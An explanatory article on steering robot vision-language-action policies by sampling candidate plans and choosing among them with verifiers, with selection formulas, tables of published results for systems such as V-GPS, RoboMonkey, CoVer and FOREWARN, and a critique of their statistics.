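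Which input to hide depends on the task. On a benchmark with only pick-and-place tasks, hiding the arm's state worked best, because the policy could do the task even without an instruction. In RoboCasa, which has many kinds of task, hiding the instruction worked better, either alone or together with the state. Policies may behave oddly when an input is missing, because they never trained without it. Jang and colleagues got their best results after fine-tuning the policy with inputs removed at random, but then the policy is no longer frozen.

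Other methods score candidates by familiarity. TACO trains a separate estimator of how often something similar to a candidate occurred in the training data, and picks the most familiar candidate. *KDPE* (2025) needs no such estimator. It draws 100 trajectories from a diffusion policy and executes the one whose eighth action falls in the most crowded region. This filters out stray samples, which helps if the policy's failures are rare accidents.

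The same rule makes things worse if the policy is usually wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 samples from the cup policy are rim grasps, grouped as tightly as the 30 handle grasps. The most crowded region will then be rim grasps, and the robot will put its gripper in the water almost every time. *RL²-VLA* (2026) points out that further samples from one policy may be variants of the same failure, so agreement among samples is weak evidence in any case.

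Wan and colleagues argue that such scores describe the policy and not the task, so a failure that looks familiar can still score highly. In their survey, the signals that are easiest to obtain tend to be the least informative about whether the robot has completed its task. MG-Select is open to a similar objection, because a policy that misunderstands "the energy can" may react strongly to the instruction and reach confidently for the wrong object.

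The DiVeR paper compares several of these methods on identical sets of 16 candidates in RoboCasa. MG-Select raised the success rate of π0.5 from 43.1% to 51.3% but lowered that of π0 from 32.2% to 28.6%. KDPE and TACO each changed both policies' rates by less than three percentage points. DiVeR, which was trained on actual successes and failures, raised the success rate by 5.9 points for π0 and 11.6 for π0.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MG-Select, since both policies use flow matching and don't output the action tokens it was designed for.

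## When does picking the highest-scored candidate help, and when does it backfire?

Suppose a policy has a chance p of producing a good plan, and the robot chooses between two of its plans. The verifier matters only when one plan is good and the other is bad. If it then picks the good one with probability a, the robot's chance of executing a good plan is

p² + 2p(1 − p)a = p + p(1 − p)(2a − 1)

The last term is the gain from steering. With p = 0.3 and a = 0.8, the robot's chance of success rises from 30% to about 43%. If a is only 0.4, it falls to about 26%. Steering changes little for a policy that almost always or almost never succeeds, because two of its plans rarely differ in outcome.

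Choosing at random among K sampled plans is no better than taking a single sample, so extra candidates help only if the verifier selects better than chance. *RoboVerify* (Liu, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a language-model agent that takes over a simulated robot after its VLA has failed. At each step, the agent proposes five actions and then judges them itself. In 120 recovery attempts, it succeeded 17.5% of the time with one sample per step, 20.0% when it executed one of the five at random, and 44.2% when it chose using its own judgments. In the *DiVeR* experiments, a random choice among 16 candidates performed within about one percentage point of a single sample.

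### Verifiers that accept or reject

Some verifiers answer only yes or no. Let t be the probability that the verifier accepts a good plan and f the probability that it accepts a bad one. It then accepts a randomly sampled plan with probability q = pt + (1 − p)f. If the robot picks at random among the accepted plans, and does nothing when there are none, its chance of success is

[1 − (1 − q)^K] · pt/q

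The bracketed term is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the K plans. The fraction pt/q is the chance that an accepted plan is good. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula for language models that submit one of several candidate answers, and nothing in the proof is specific to language.

The table compares success rates for a fairly good verifier (t = 0.8, f = 0.1) with those of an oracle verifier, which succeeds whenever at least one plan is good.

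| Candidates | p = 0.3, oracle | p = 0.3, verifier | p = 0.05, oracle | p = 0.05, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.30 |

With six candidates and p = 0.3, meaning 30% of sampled plans are good, the verifier accepts at least one plan 89% of the time, and 77% of the plans the robot executes are good. With p = 0.05, the same verifier accepts at least one plan 58% of the time, and only about 30% of the executed plans are good. Good plans are so rare in the second case that a 10% false-acceptance rate lets through more bad plans than good ones.

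More candidates make it likelier that the verifier accepts something, but they don't make an accepted plan any more likely to be good. Success therefore can't rise above pt/q, which is 0.77 in the easier case and 0.30 in the harder one. The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. Among accepted plans, the ratio of good to bad is

[p/(1 − p)] · (t/f)

so this verifier multiplies the policy's own odds by eight. For 90% of executed plans to be good when p is 0.05, t/f would have to be 171. With t at 0.8, the verifier could accept fewer than one bad plan in 200.

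False acceptances matter less when K is small. Iyengar shows that they lower the success rate by at most Kf, compared with a verifier that has the same t but no false acceptances. With three candidates and f = 0.01, the loss is at most three percentage points.

A bad plan can be worse than doing nothing, since it might spill the water, but the formula doesn't account for this. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this kind of harm in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models write programs until one passed a set of unit tests, then checked that program with more thorough tests and subtracted a penalty if it was wrong. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computation was free, and was sometimes zero when the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the value of a correct one.

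This happens because some problems are harder than others. For example, half of a robot's scenes might have p = 0.3 and the other half p = 0.05, with a reward of 1 for a good plan, −1 for a bad one, and 0 for doing nothing. With the verifier from the table, the average reward peaks at 0.13 with five or six candidates and falls to 0.07 with 50. By the sixth candidate, the verifier has usually accepted a plan in the easy scenes, so further samples mostly add false acceptances in the hard ones.

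Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models wrote more programs that passed the limited tests but failed the thorough ones. A weak model may therefore have both a lower p and a higher f. Some of their models couldn't match a single attempt by a much stronger model, no matter how many samples they drew. If robot policies behave similarly, a verifier's error rate measured on a strong policy's plans will underestimate its error rate on a weak policy's plans.

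### Candidates that fail together

The calculations so far use one value of p for each kind of scene. Averaging p over scenes and putting the average into the formula gives results that are too high. Suppose a policy succeeds 60% of the time in half its scenes and never in the others. Its average is 30%, and the formula then gives an 88% success rate for an oracle choosing among six plans. The true rate is 50%, because all six plans fail in the scenes the policy can't handle.

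In Iyengar's example, the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved maths problems in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be right 96% of the time, but the measured solve rates bring that down to 61%. For 44 of the 128 problems, the model almost never found the right answer. The kitchen policy's cabinet scenes, described earlier, show the same pattern.

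When every plan in a scene is bad, extra candidates only give the verifier more chances to accept one. If it accepts each bad plan with probability f = 0.1 and its errors are independent, it accepts at least one of six plans 47% of the time and at least one of twenty 88% of the time. If the verifier must always select a plan, the robot executes a bad one every time.

### Graded scores

Most verifiers give each candidate a score, and the robot executes the one with the highest. Measure the true value of plans in units of their own standard deviation, and let each score be the true value plus an independent error with standard deviation σ. If values and errors are both Gaussian, the winner's true value is on average above that of a random plan by

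m_K / √(1 + σ²)

where m_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²), so the highest is expected to lie m_K · √(1 + σ²) above the average. Only a fraction 1/(1 + σ²) of that lead reflects true value, and multiplying the two gives the formula.

| Candidates | No error (σ = 0) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
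| 6 | 1.27 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.12 |

Under these assumptions, selection always helps, even with a poor verifier, and adding candidates always helps a little more. Going from six candidates to 100 only doubles the gain.

The gain is much smaller when the candidates have similar values. If a share r of the variation in value comes from the scene and is the same for all the candidates, the gain becomes

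m_K · (1 − r) / √(1 − r + σ²)

Picking the highest-scored candidate helps less when the candidates are similar. With six candidates whose true values are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and independent verifier errors with standard deviation σ = 1, the expected gain over a random pick is 0.90 if the candidates' values are uncorrelated. It falls to 0.12 if their correlation is r = 0.9. An error that is the same for every candidate does no harm, so a verifier that is too optimistic about a whole scene can still rank the plans in it correctly.

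The winning plan's score overestimates its true value on average, because a plan is more likely to win when its scoring error is positive. With σ = 1 and six candidates, the winning score is 1.79 above average, while the plan's true value is only 0.90 above average. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. The robot has still made the best choice available, but it should allow for this overestimate when deciding whether the plan is good enough to execute.

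### When the top score marks the largest mistake

When a verifier's errors are Gaussian, large ones are so rare that a very high score remains good evidence of a good plan. Many learned models instead make heavy-tailed errors, meaning that most are small but a few are enormous. A very high score is then more likely to come from an enormous error than from an excellent plan. If such errors are equally common among good and bad plans, the gain from picking the highest-scored plan rises at first as candidates are added, but eventually falls back towards zero, so a robot with thousands of candidates does about as well as one that chooses at random.

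Selection makes the robot worse than the unsteered policy only if the errors favour bad plans. Suppose 30% of plans are good, and the verifier ranks every good plan above every bad one, except for 2% of all plans, which are bad but get the highest scores. These could be grasps that look perfect from the camera's angle but miss the object. The robot succeeds if its K candidates include at least one good plan and none of these deceptive ones, which has probability

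0.98^K − 0.68^K

The success rate is 30% with one candidate, 81% with eight and 52% with 32. With 60 or more, the robot does worse than without steering. Yet this verifier ranks a random good plan above a random bad one 97% of the time, so it would look excellent on an ordinary accuracy test.

Iyengar derives the general rule. If H(Y) is the share of all candidates that score below a good candidate with score Y, the chance that the winner is good is

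K · p · E[H(Y)^(K−1)]

because all the other K − 1 candidates have to score lower. As K grows, this approaches the share of good candidates among those with the very highest scores, which in the example is zero. A robot that picks at random among all accepted plans instead approaches the average quality of the accepted plans. Either limit can be the higher one, depending on the verifier.

Theorists have reached similar conclusions about language models. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes work showing that the average reward of best-of-K selection may not keep improving with K if the generator covers the good answers poorly, even when the verifier's mean squared error is limited for each prompt. A small average error can include a few large ones. For example, a verifier with a root mean squared error of 0.1 could have an error of 1 on one candidate in 100, and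 a set of 100 candidates would include at least one such candidate 63% of the time.

The chance of encountering a rare verifier error grows over a task because the robot chooses a plan repeatedly. If it chooses among eight plans twenty times, the verifier scores 160 candidates. If one candidate in 1,000 is a bad plan with a very high score, there is a 15% chance that at least one appears during the task.

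### What happens on robots

Robots have so far shown little sign of doing worse as the number of candidates, K, grows, at least over the range researchers have tried. The *DiVeR* paper compares several methods on LIBERO-Long, a simulated benchmark of ten long tasks. Without steering, the π0 policy succeeded in 83.5% of attempts.

| Method | 4 candidates | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDPE | 83.5% | 84.5% | 82.8% | 82.3% |
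| MG-Select | 82.0% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 86.3% |
| TACO | 84.2% | 83.0% | 83.5% | 85.0% |
| DiVeR | 84.0% | 86.3% | 87.5% | 89.3% |

KDPE, which picks the candidate in the most crowded region, fell slightly below the unsteered policy. The paper evaluated 200 starting scenes and averaged over three random seeds, so a drop of about two points could easily be chance, and with the stronger π0.5 policy KDPE improved between 8 and 32 candidates. Over-optimisation also seems an unlikely explanation, because KDPE selects typical movements rather than extreme ones. DiVeR's own verifier was still improving at 32 candidates. For CoVer, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues found that the action selected from 16 candidates was 11% closer to the demonstrator's action than the policy's single most likely action was.

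Distribution shift, where the verifier has to judge plans or scenes unlike those in its training data, does more visible damage. It probably explains why V-GPS lowered π0.5's average success rate from 25.5% to 17.2% on 11 simulated tasks in *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers*. Each task had 200 steered attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. The effect varied by task, however, and on one task V-GPS raised success from 9.9% to 31.5%. When Kwok and colleagues used V-GPS to steer OpenVLA on a real arm, success fell from 35% to 30%, but this was a difference of only two attempts out of 40 for each method.

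The UF-OPS paper also shows that mismatched verifiers can do more damage when the search is stronger. On a simulated task in which two arms hand over a hammer, one policy succeeded 56.6% of the time on its own. Choosing the best of ten candidates with the mismatched verifiers described earlier, which were trained on another policy's runs, lowered this slightly, to between 54% and 55%. Using the same verifiers for guidance, which pushes each movement toward a higher score while the policy is generating it, lowered success to 42.3% with the time-to-success estimator and to 13.6% with the success classifier. With verifiers trained on the policy's own runs, guidance raised success to about 65%.

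Choosing among the policy's own plans limits the harm a misleading score can do, whereas guidance can keep raising the score by pushing plans toward movements the policy would rarely produce. The mismatched verifiers did no harm when the search was weak, but they did when it was strong.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy describe general-purpose VLMs as overconfident and prone to agreement bias, which means accepting plausible but wrong answers. In one of their examples, the user asks the robot to put a block into the hole on their "dominant-hand side", and all the sampled plans use the right-hand hole. The VLM strongly favours that option, even though the user could be left-handed. On their cup task, FOREWARN's uncalibrated VLM raised success by 45 percentage points when the instruction was clear but by only 15 when it was ambiguous, in 20 trials of each kind.

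Small errors in judgement add up over a task. Liu and colleagues model a recovery of n steps as succeeding with probability s^n, where s is the chance that a single step goes well. They estimate s at 0.943 for a single sample per step and 0.983 with their verifier, which raises the predicted success rate over 20 steps from 31% to 71%. A bad verifier that lowered s from 0.943 to 0.92 would reduce the same 20-step success rate from 31% to 19%. Real steps are not independent, since a clumsy grasp makes the next step harder, but the model fits their results well.

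### What reduces the risk

One remedy is to average several verifiers. With four verifiers whose errors are independent with σ = 1, the gain for six candidates rises from 0.90 to 1.13. But verifiers often make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the gain rises only to 0.93. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

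Majority voting can even make the verdicts worse. For example, a judge might accept good plans 90% of the time, accept the one bad plan in seven that is deceptive 70% of the time, and always reject the other bad plans. A single vote then accepts good plans at a rate of t = 0.9 and bad plans at a rate of f = 0.1, so t/f is 9. With very many votes, the judge accepts all the good plans and all the deceptive ones, so t/f falls to 7. If every bad plan had the same 10% chance of being accepted on each vote, three votes would raise t/f to about 35. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the ceiling on success whenever it increases f by a larger factor than t. Real language-model judges met this condition on the maths problems but not on a set of science questions.

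Another approach is to trust high scores less when the plans are unfamiliar. In the Gaussian model, the best estimate of a plan's value is its score, measured from the average, divided by 1 + σ². This can change the ranking when some scores are less certain than others. A plan with a score of 3 and σ = 1.5 has an estimated value of 0.92, while a plan with a score of 2 and σ = 0.5 has an estimated value of 1.6 and is the better choice. Wan and colleagues describe MOPO, a related method in offline reinforcement learning that trains several models to predict what an action will do and penalises actions whose outcomes are uncertain.

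Conservative training builds this caution into the verifier. V-GPS uses this method, but its results on unfamiliar tasks show that conservative training is not always enough. UF-OPS avoids the need for it by training on the policy's own successes and failures. More training data also helps. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 37.5% to 46.3% as Kwok and colleagues enlarged the set of comparisons used to train RoboMonkey's verifier.

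Softer selection makes the robot less dependent on the single highest score. In the example with 2% deceptive plans, a robot that picks at random among the top four of 32 candidates succeeds about 84% of the time, compared with 52% if it always takes the top one. When the errors are Gaussian, the same rule loses roughly a quarter of the gain. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* cites a theoretical result that supports softer selection, in which a form of rejection sampling keeps improving where best-of-K selection may not. V-GPS can also choose at random, favouring higher scores, but its results don't show whether this protects a robot from a bad verifier.

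Keeping K small is the simplest protection, and it gives up little because the first few candidates bring most of the gain. The best K still depends on the policy and the verifier. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, estimates p, t and f from labelled samples and uses the formulas to choose the number of candidates and verifier calls. On seven language-model benchmarks, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short on at least one benchmark. SPLIT typically needs 8 to 64 labelled samples per task, which are easy to collect for maths answers but slow to collect on a real robot.

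Giving the verifier measurements to check can also help. In RoboVerify, a program calculates where each candidate would move the gripper, how far the gripper would open, and how close it would come to nearby points that the candidates have measured. The verifier must mark down any candidate whose explanation contradicts these numbers. Liu and colleagues added this step because a model that judges its own proposals by their explanations tends to accept those explanations. Removing the measurements lowered the success rate in the 120 recovery attempts from 44.2% to 32.5%.

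### How researchers validate a verifier

In their survey, Wan and colleagues found three ways of testing robot verifiers. The most common is to measure how often the verifier agrees with human labels on a fixed set of recordings. Studies often report the result without a margin of error, although 83% agreement on 100 clips has a margin of about seven percentage points either way at 95% confidence. Few studies report how often their human labellers make mistakes.

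A verifier's accuracy on one kind of video may not carry over to another. The survey cites GE-Sim 2.0, where the same verifier's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real videos and videos generated by a world model. This matters for systems such as FOREWARN that judge predicted outcomes. Accuracy can also fall when the verifier has to rank plans for the same scene, as steering requires. In Iyengar's data on software repairs, a verifier ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 79% of the time when answers were pooled across tasks, but 75% of the time when both came from the same task.

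The selection formulas also show why overall accuracy is not enough to judge a verifier. If 5% of plans are good, a verifier that rejects everything is 95% accurate but useless. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting false acceptances and false rejections separately, with the number of labels used to estimate each. With both rates and an estimate of p, one can calculate the ceiling pt/q before running the robot.

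The second test is to train a policy with the verifier, or on data the verifier has filtered, and measure how well the policy performs. This shows the verifier's actual benefit but takes a lot of resources, and Wan and colleagues found few studies that report both policy performance and agreement with labels for the same verifier. For steering, the equivalent is the closed-loop success rate, which includes the effects of the verifier's errors on later decisions.

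The third test is to search for plans that score highly but fail. For language models, researchers have measured how far a model can be optimised against a learned reward before its true performance begins to fall. Wan and colleagues found no comparable shared benchmark for robots. They propose scoring a policy before and after training with both the training verifier and a panel of verifiers not used in training. If the training verifier's score rises by 0.30 and the panel's by 0.12, 40% of the improvement counts as confirmed. A similar check for steering would be to raise K and see whether the panel's scores, or preferably the robot's success rate, keep rising with the winning score.

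Wan and colleagues consider average accuracy sufficient for a verifier that ranks candidates, because the policy produces them without access to the score. They require more than average accuracy when a policy trains against the score, because training pushes the policy toward plans that the verifier overrates. Best-of-K selection seems to lie between these cases. Average accuracy is a reasonable guide with six candidates, but with thousands, picking the highest score also favors plans that the verifier overrates.

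The survey's main conclusion is that the most convenient verifiers tend to be the least trustworthy. In its terms, a verifier is available if its verdicts are early, frequent and easy to obtain, and credible if a high score is strong evidence that the robot has done the task. People are the most direct judges of whether a task went well, but their time is expensive. Written rules are easy to apply and can be very reliable, provided the robot has the positions of the relevant objects and the rule matches what the user wants. Learned verifiers work from camera images and can score every step, but they may fail on unfamiliar scenes. Scores from the policy itself are the easiest to obtain and the least informative.

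Wan and colleagues see this trade-off as a pattern across the literature, but they did not measure it. A verifier can score plans well with little compute if someone has already collected the right training data, as was done for DiVeR.

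## How much has steering raised success rates in experiments?

In their developers' own tests, steering systems have raised average success rates by 3 to 31 percentage points, and by 53 in one small experiment. The table shows results for V-GPS (Nakamoto and colleagues), FOREWARN (Wu and colleagues), RoboMonkey (Kwok and colleagues), and CoVer (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues), along with two results from the DiVeR paper. All are closed-loop success rates, averaged over the tasks in each test. SIMPLER is a simulator that recreates real tests of a WidowX arm and a Google robot, and PolaRiS simulates harder tasks in cluttered scenes.

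| System | Test | Base policy | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-GPS | Real WidowX arm, 6 tasks, 20 attempts each | Octo-small-1.5 | 24% | 44% |
| V-GPS | SIMPLER, 6 tasks, 50 attempts each | Early version of OpenVLA | 24% | 27% |
| FOREWARN | Real Franka arm, 3 tasks, 10 or 20 attempts each | Diffusion policy | 20% | 73% |
| FOREWARN | The same tasks with changed instructions | Diffusion policy | 40% | 70% |
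| RoboMonkey | Real WidowX arm, 4 unfamiliar tasks, 10 attempts each | OpenVLA | 35% | 60% |
| RoboMonkey | SIMPLER, 4 familiar tasks | OpenVLA | 38–39% | 47.5% |
| RoboMonkey | LIBERO-Long, 10 tasks, 500 attempts in total | OpenVLA, fine-tuned | 49.8% | 56.5% |
| CoVer | SIMPLER, 4 familiar tasks | π0 | 41.5% | 57.0% |
| CoVer | SIMPLER, 3 unfamiliar tasks | π0 | 29.7% | 61.0% |
| CoVer | PolaRiS, 3 tasks, 150 attempts each | π0.5 | 3.8% | 13.1% |
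| DiVeR | LIBERO-Long, 10 tasks | π0 | 83.5% | 89.3% |
| DiVeR | RoboCasa | π0.5 | 43.1% | 54.7% |

FOREWARN raised success from 30% to 80% with the cup, from 20% to 70% with the bag of chips, and from 10% to 70% with a fork that the arm had to put in a bowl. When Wu and colleagues changed the instructions to call for a different grasp, FOREWARN raised the rates from 50% to 80%, 40% to 70%, and 30% to 60%. The unsteered policy did better with the changed instructions because it already tended to use the grasps those instructions called for.

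Without steering, the policy made a sound handle grasp on the cup about 30% of the time, made a sound rim grasp about 50% of the time, and otherwise failed outright. FOREWARN succeeded 80% of the time with either instruction. This equals the sum of the two unsteered rates, as expected if FOREWARN always picked the wanted grasp but prevented none of the outright failures. With so few attempts the match may be a coincidence, but it supports the idea that the policy's main problem with the cup was choosing the wrong grasp.

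The plain success classifier that Wu and colleagues built on the same world model matched FOREWARN on the original instructions, with success rates of 80%, 70% and 70%. With the changed instructions, its success rates fell to 0%, 10% and 20%, well below those of the unsteered policy, which sometimes chose the grasp that was now correct by chance.

Control experiments suggest that the gains come from the verifier's choices and not just from drawing more samples. In SIMPLER, the Octo-small policy put an eggplant in a basket in 49% of attempts. It did no better when Nakamoto and colleagues chose one of its samples at random, but choosing with V-GPS raised the rate to 84%. When the candidates were random movements instead of Octo-small's samples, V-GPS never succeeded. In the FOREWARN experiments, a vision-language model that chose among plans without a world model succeeded 27% of the time on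 average with the original instructions, compared with 20% for the unsteered policy and 73% for FOREWARN.

### How certain the gains are

Most of the real-robot tests are small. If a robot succeeds in five of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Pooling the tasks helps. Treating all attempts as independent gives these approximate 95% confidence intervals for the average gain:

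- V-GPS on six real tasks: 8 to 32 points
- RoboMonkey on four real tasks: 4 to 46 points
- FOREWARN on its original instructions, assuming ten attempts per task: 32 to 75 points
- FOREWARN on its changed instructions, with the same assumption: 6 to 54 points

All four intervals exclude zero, so steering probably helped in these experiments, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. Results for single tasks are even weaker evidence. V-GPS raised the success rate for putting a sweet potato on a cloth from 30% to 35%, which is one more success in 20 attempts.

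The number of trials in the FOREWARN experiments is unclear. Wu and colleagues report running 20 per method, but their error bars are consistent with ten. For a success rate of 30%, the paper gives a standard error of 0.14, which matches ten trials (√(0.3 × 0.7/10) = 0.14), whereas 20 trials would give 0.10. All 30 success rates in the same table are also multiples of 10%. With 20 trials, each success adds five percentage points, so about half of the rates should end in a five.

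The number of attempts matters most for individual tasks. If steering had no effect on the cup task, a difference as large as that between 30% and 80% would arise by chance about 7% of the time with ten attempts per method, but about 0.5% of the time with 20. The average difference over the three tasks is convincing with either number of attempts.

RoboMonkey's results on LIBERO-Long have a similar problem. Kwok and colleagues report 500 trials, which would be 50 for each of the ten tasks, so each task's success rate should be an even percentage. All of OpenVLA's rates are even, but five of RoboMonkey's ten are odd. RoboMonkey may have had more trials, or its figures may be averages over several runs. With 500 trials per method, the 6.7-point gain has a margin of error of about six points.

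Choosing the best settings after seeing the results also inflates some of the simulated gains. Nakamoto and colleagues tried six combinations of candidate number and selection temperature for V-GPS in simulation and reported the best for each policy. Kwok and colleagues also tried six combinations for RoboMonkey and reported the best for each task. Even if none of the settings had an effect, the best of the six would appear to help by chance. For V-GPS with OpenVLA, this effect would add about 2.4 points on average if the errors of the six settings are independent. The reported gain was about three points, so it is weak evidence that V-GPS helped OpenVLA at all.

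Small gains take many attempts to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 35% to 60%, researchers need about 60 attempts per method. For an improvement from 40% to 50%, they need nearly 400. Running that many is feasible in a simulator but slow on a real arm, so most real-robot studies run fewer and can detect only large effects.

### What the headline figures compare

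Nakamoto and colleagues report that V-GPS raised the success rate on real-world tasks by 82% in relative terms. The robot succeeded in 53 of 120 attempts with steering and 29 of 120 without it, a gain of 20 percentage points.

For CoVer, the abstract reports gains of 22 points on familiar tasks and 13 on unfamiliar ones, compared with spending the same data on training the policy. These figures match a combined system, which used both the verifier and a policy trained on rephrased instructions:

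| System | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 41.5% | 29.7% |
| π0 trained on rephrased instructions | 44.0% | 48.7% |
| π0 with CoVer | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| Both together | 65.5% | 62.0% |

On familiar tasks, the combined system's success rate is 21.5 percentage points higher than that of the policy given extra training, and on unfamiliar tasks it is 13.3 points higher. With the verifier alone, the leads are 13.0 and 12.3 points, although Kwok, Zhang and colleagues give them as 15 and 12 in their text. Verification alone still did better than the extra training, but its lead on familiar tasks is only about 60% of the headline 21.5 points.

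CoVer's test on a real WidowX arm also uses the trained policy as its baseline. The two tasks were putting a Red Bull can on a plate and putting a Pepto-Bismol bottle on a plate. CoVer's success rate was 30 percentage points higher on one task and 60 higher on the other, for a reported average gain of 45. The unsteered π0 often failed to start moving and never succeeded. The text does not state how many attempts the robot made, so a margin of error cannot be calculated.

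All of CoVer's tests used instructions that another system had deliberately made awkward. For example, the robot had to "Arrange the lush green element atop the yellowish-orange element" when the task was to stack a green block on a yellow one. Because CoVer rephrases instructions, part of its gain may come from plainer wording. The random rephrasings described earlier didn't help on average, which suggests that the verifier's choices mattered. But that control used only one rephrasing per task, so one bad rephrasing could ruin a task's result. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues did not test the original plain instructions, so their results don't show how much CoVer helps a user who gives clear instructions.

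*Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* reports that steering with VERITAS consistently improved on the unsteered policies. In simulation, fine-tuning the policy on its successful steered runs produced an average gain of 10%, which reflects the value of steering as a way to collect training data. On real tasks, fine-tuning on the robot's own steered runs gave a benefit within 5% of that of fine-tuning on human demonstrations.

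### When other researchers test the same verifier

V-GPS improved all five policies in its developers' simulated tests but has done worse in several later studies. Kwok and colleagues found that it lowered OpenVLA's success rate both in SIMPLER and on a real arm, but they used a later version of OpenVLA than V-GPS's developers, Nakamoto and colleagues. On the four WidowX tasks in SIMPLER, the early version succeeded only 5% of the time, and V-GPS raised this to 7%. The later version succeeded in 38–39% of attempts on the same tasks. Most of V-GPS's overall gain came from the two tasks with the Google robot, where the average rose from 62% to 69%, and Kwok and colleagues did not test that robot. The two results therefore conflict less than they appear to. A verifier may help, or at least not harm, a policy that rarely succeeds and still make a better policy worse.

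The settings on the real arm also differed. Nakamoto and colleagues drew 50 candidates and always executed the highest-scoring one. Kwok and colleagues drew ten and picked one at random, with a preference for higher scores. This weaker selection would tend to reduce any effect of V-GPS, good or bad. But it can't explain the result in simulation, because there Kwok and colleagues tried the same six combinations of settings as Nakamoto and colleagues and reported the best for each task.

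V-GPS is also sensitive to the number of candidates. Nakamoto and colleagues trained a second value function with a different algorithm, IQL, and tested both on the eggplant task, which Octo-small completed in 49% of attempts without steering:

| Candidates | V-GPS, main version | V-GPS with IQL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 59% |
| 30 | 81% | 47% |
| 50 | 84% | 42% |
| 100 | 63% | 35% |

These are the clearest signs so far that having more candidates can make a robot perform worse. With IQL, the steered policy already did slightly worse than the unsteered one at 30 candidates. On a second task, picking up a can, neither version declined steadily, so the effect depends on the task. Kwok and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the chosen actions with those of human demonstrators. V-GPS's choices began to get worse beyond eight candidates, while RoboMonkey's kept improving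 up to 64.

V-GPS also made two newer policies, π0.5 and π0, perform worse in the experiments described earlier. In its developers' experiments, it succeeded on robots and tasks close to the value function's training data, which came from the WidowX and Google robots. The developers write that it has limited ability to handle completely new objects and instructions.

RoboMonkey had the same trouble in the later CoVer experiments, where Kwok, Zhang and colleagues used it to steer π0:

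| Task in SIMPLER | π0 alone | π0 with RoboMonkey | π0 with CoVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot on plate | 48% | 0% | 48% |
| Eggplant in basket | 74% | 13% | 89% |
| Spoon on towel | 27% | 10% | 40% |
| Block stacking | 17% | 7% | 51% |
| Red Bull can on plate | 6% | 19% | 51% |
| Zucchini on towel | 30% | 10% | 41% |
| Tennis ball in basket | 53% | 45% | 91% |

On the first four tasks, RoboMonkey lowered π0's average success rate from 41.5% to 7.5%. In its own paper, RoboMonkey raised OpenVLA's average on the same tasks to 47.5%, but that test used a different policy, instruction wording and form of action. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the change of policy. RoboMonkey's verifier had learned from OpenVLA's actions, which differ from π0's, and judging one step at a time broke up π0's action chunks. The awkward instructions may also have contributed, but the experiment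 doesn't separate the effects of the three changes.

The RoboMonkey paper had given some reason to expect better results. Kwok and colleagues paired the verifier with Octo and CogACT, two policies that also produce chunks, and the actions it selected were closer to the demonstrator's than the policies' own. They blended overlapping chunks into single actions before scoring them, which may have helped. But they compared individual actions with recorded ones and did not run the robot. A verifier can do well in such a test and still make a task fail, because one badly chosen action can disrupt the ones that follow.

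The results fit better with verifiers transferring poorly to policies they were not trained for, as in the UF-OPS experiments, than with uneven tuning. Researchers usually know their own system best and spend less time tuning a competitor's, but that is an incomplete explanation here because the same person led the work on both CoVer and RoboMonkey and knew the older system well. A published gain is therefore good evidence about the verifier and policy tested together, but much weaker evidence about a new pairing.

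### Which tasks gain most

Steering has helped most with tasks in which the policy already does nearly the right thing. The best example is a task in which the arm has to lift a slippery eggplant out of a sink and over a wall into a basket. V-GPS raised Octo-small's success rate on this task by 35 percentage points, RoboMonkey raised OpenVLA's by 19, and CoVer raised π0's by 15. V-GPS had little effect on Octo-small's other WidowX tasks. The success rate for putting a spoon on a towel fell from 52% to 46%, and the rate for stacking blocks stayed at 7%.

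On the real arm, much of V-GPS's gain came from correcting Octo's badly timed releases. V-GPS gave higher scores to keeping the gripper closed until the mushroom was over the cloth. The success rate rose from 35% to 70% on that task, and from 10% to 30% on putting the sushi in the pot.

Large gains also occur when the robot can do the movement but goes for the wrong object. In the Red Bull task, VLAs often reach for a red Coca-Cola can because the name contains "red", although the Red Bull can is blue. CoVer raised π0's success rate on this task from 6% to 51%. On the carrot task, the success rate stayed at 48% with CoVer.

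RoboMonkey's gains on LIBERO-Long varied widely between tasks. Success rates rose by 23 percentage points for putting soup and sauce in a basket, 13 for putting mugs on plates, and 11 for putting a mug and a pudding on a plate. These three tasks account for 47 of the 67 points gained across all ten tasks. The success rate rose by only two points for putting a mug in a microwave and one point for putting a bowl in a drawer. It stayed at 26% for putting two moka pots on a stove and at 58% for turning on the stove and placing a moka pot on it.

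Kwok and colleagues do not explain this difference. Success rates rose most on tasks that involve dropping or placing loose objects in fairly large targets, where a small correction to a grasp or release may be enough. A moka pot is awkward to hold and easy to knock over, so perhaps nearly all of the policy's samples failed in the same way. RoboMonkey's majority vote on the gripper command may also have limited the corrections it could make.

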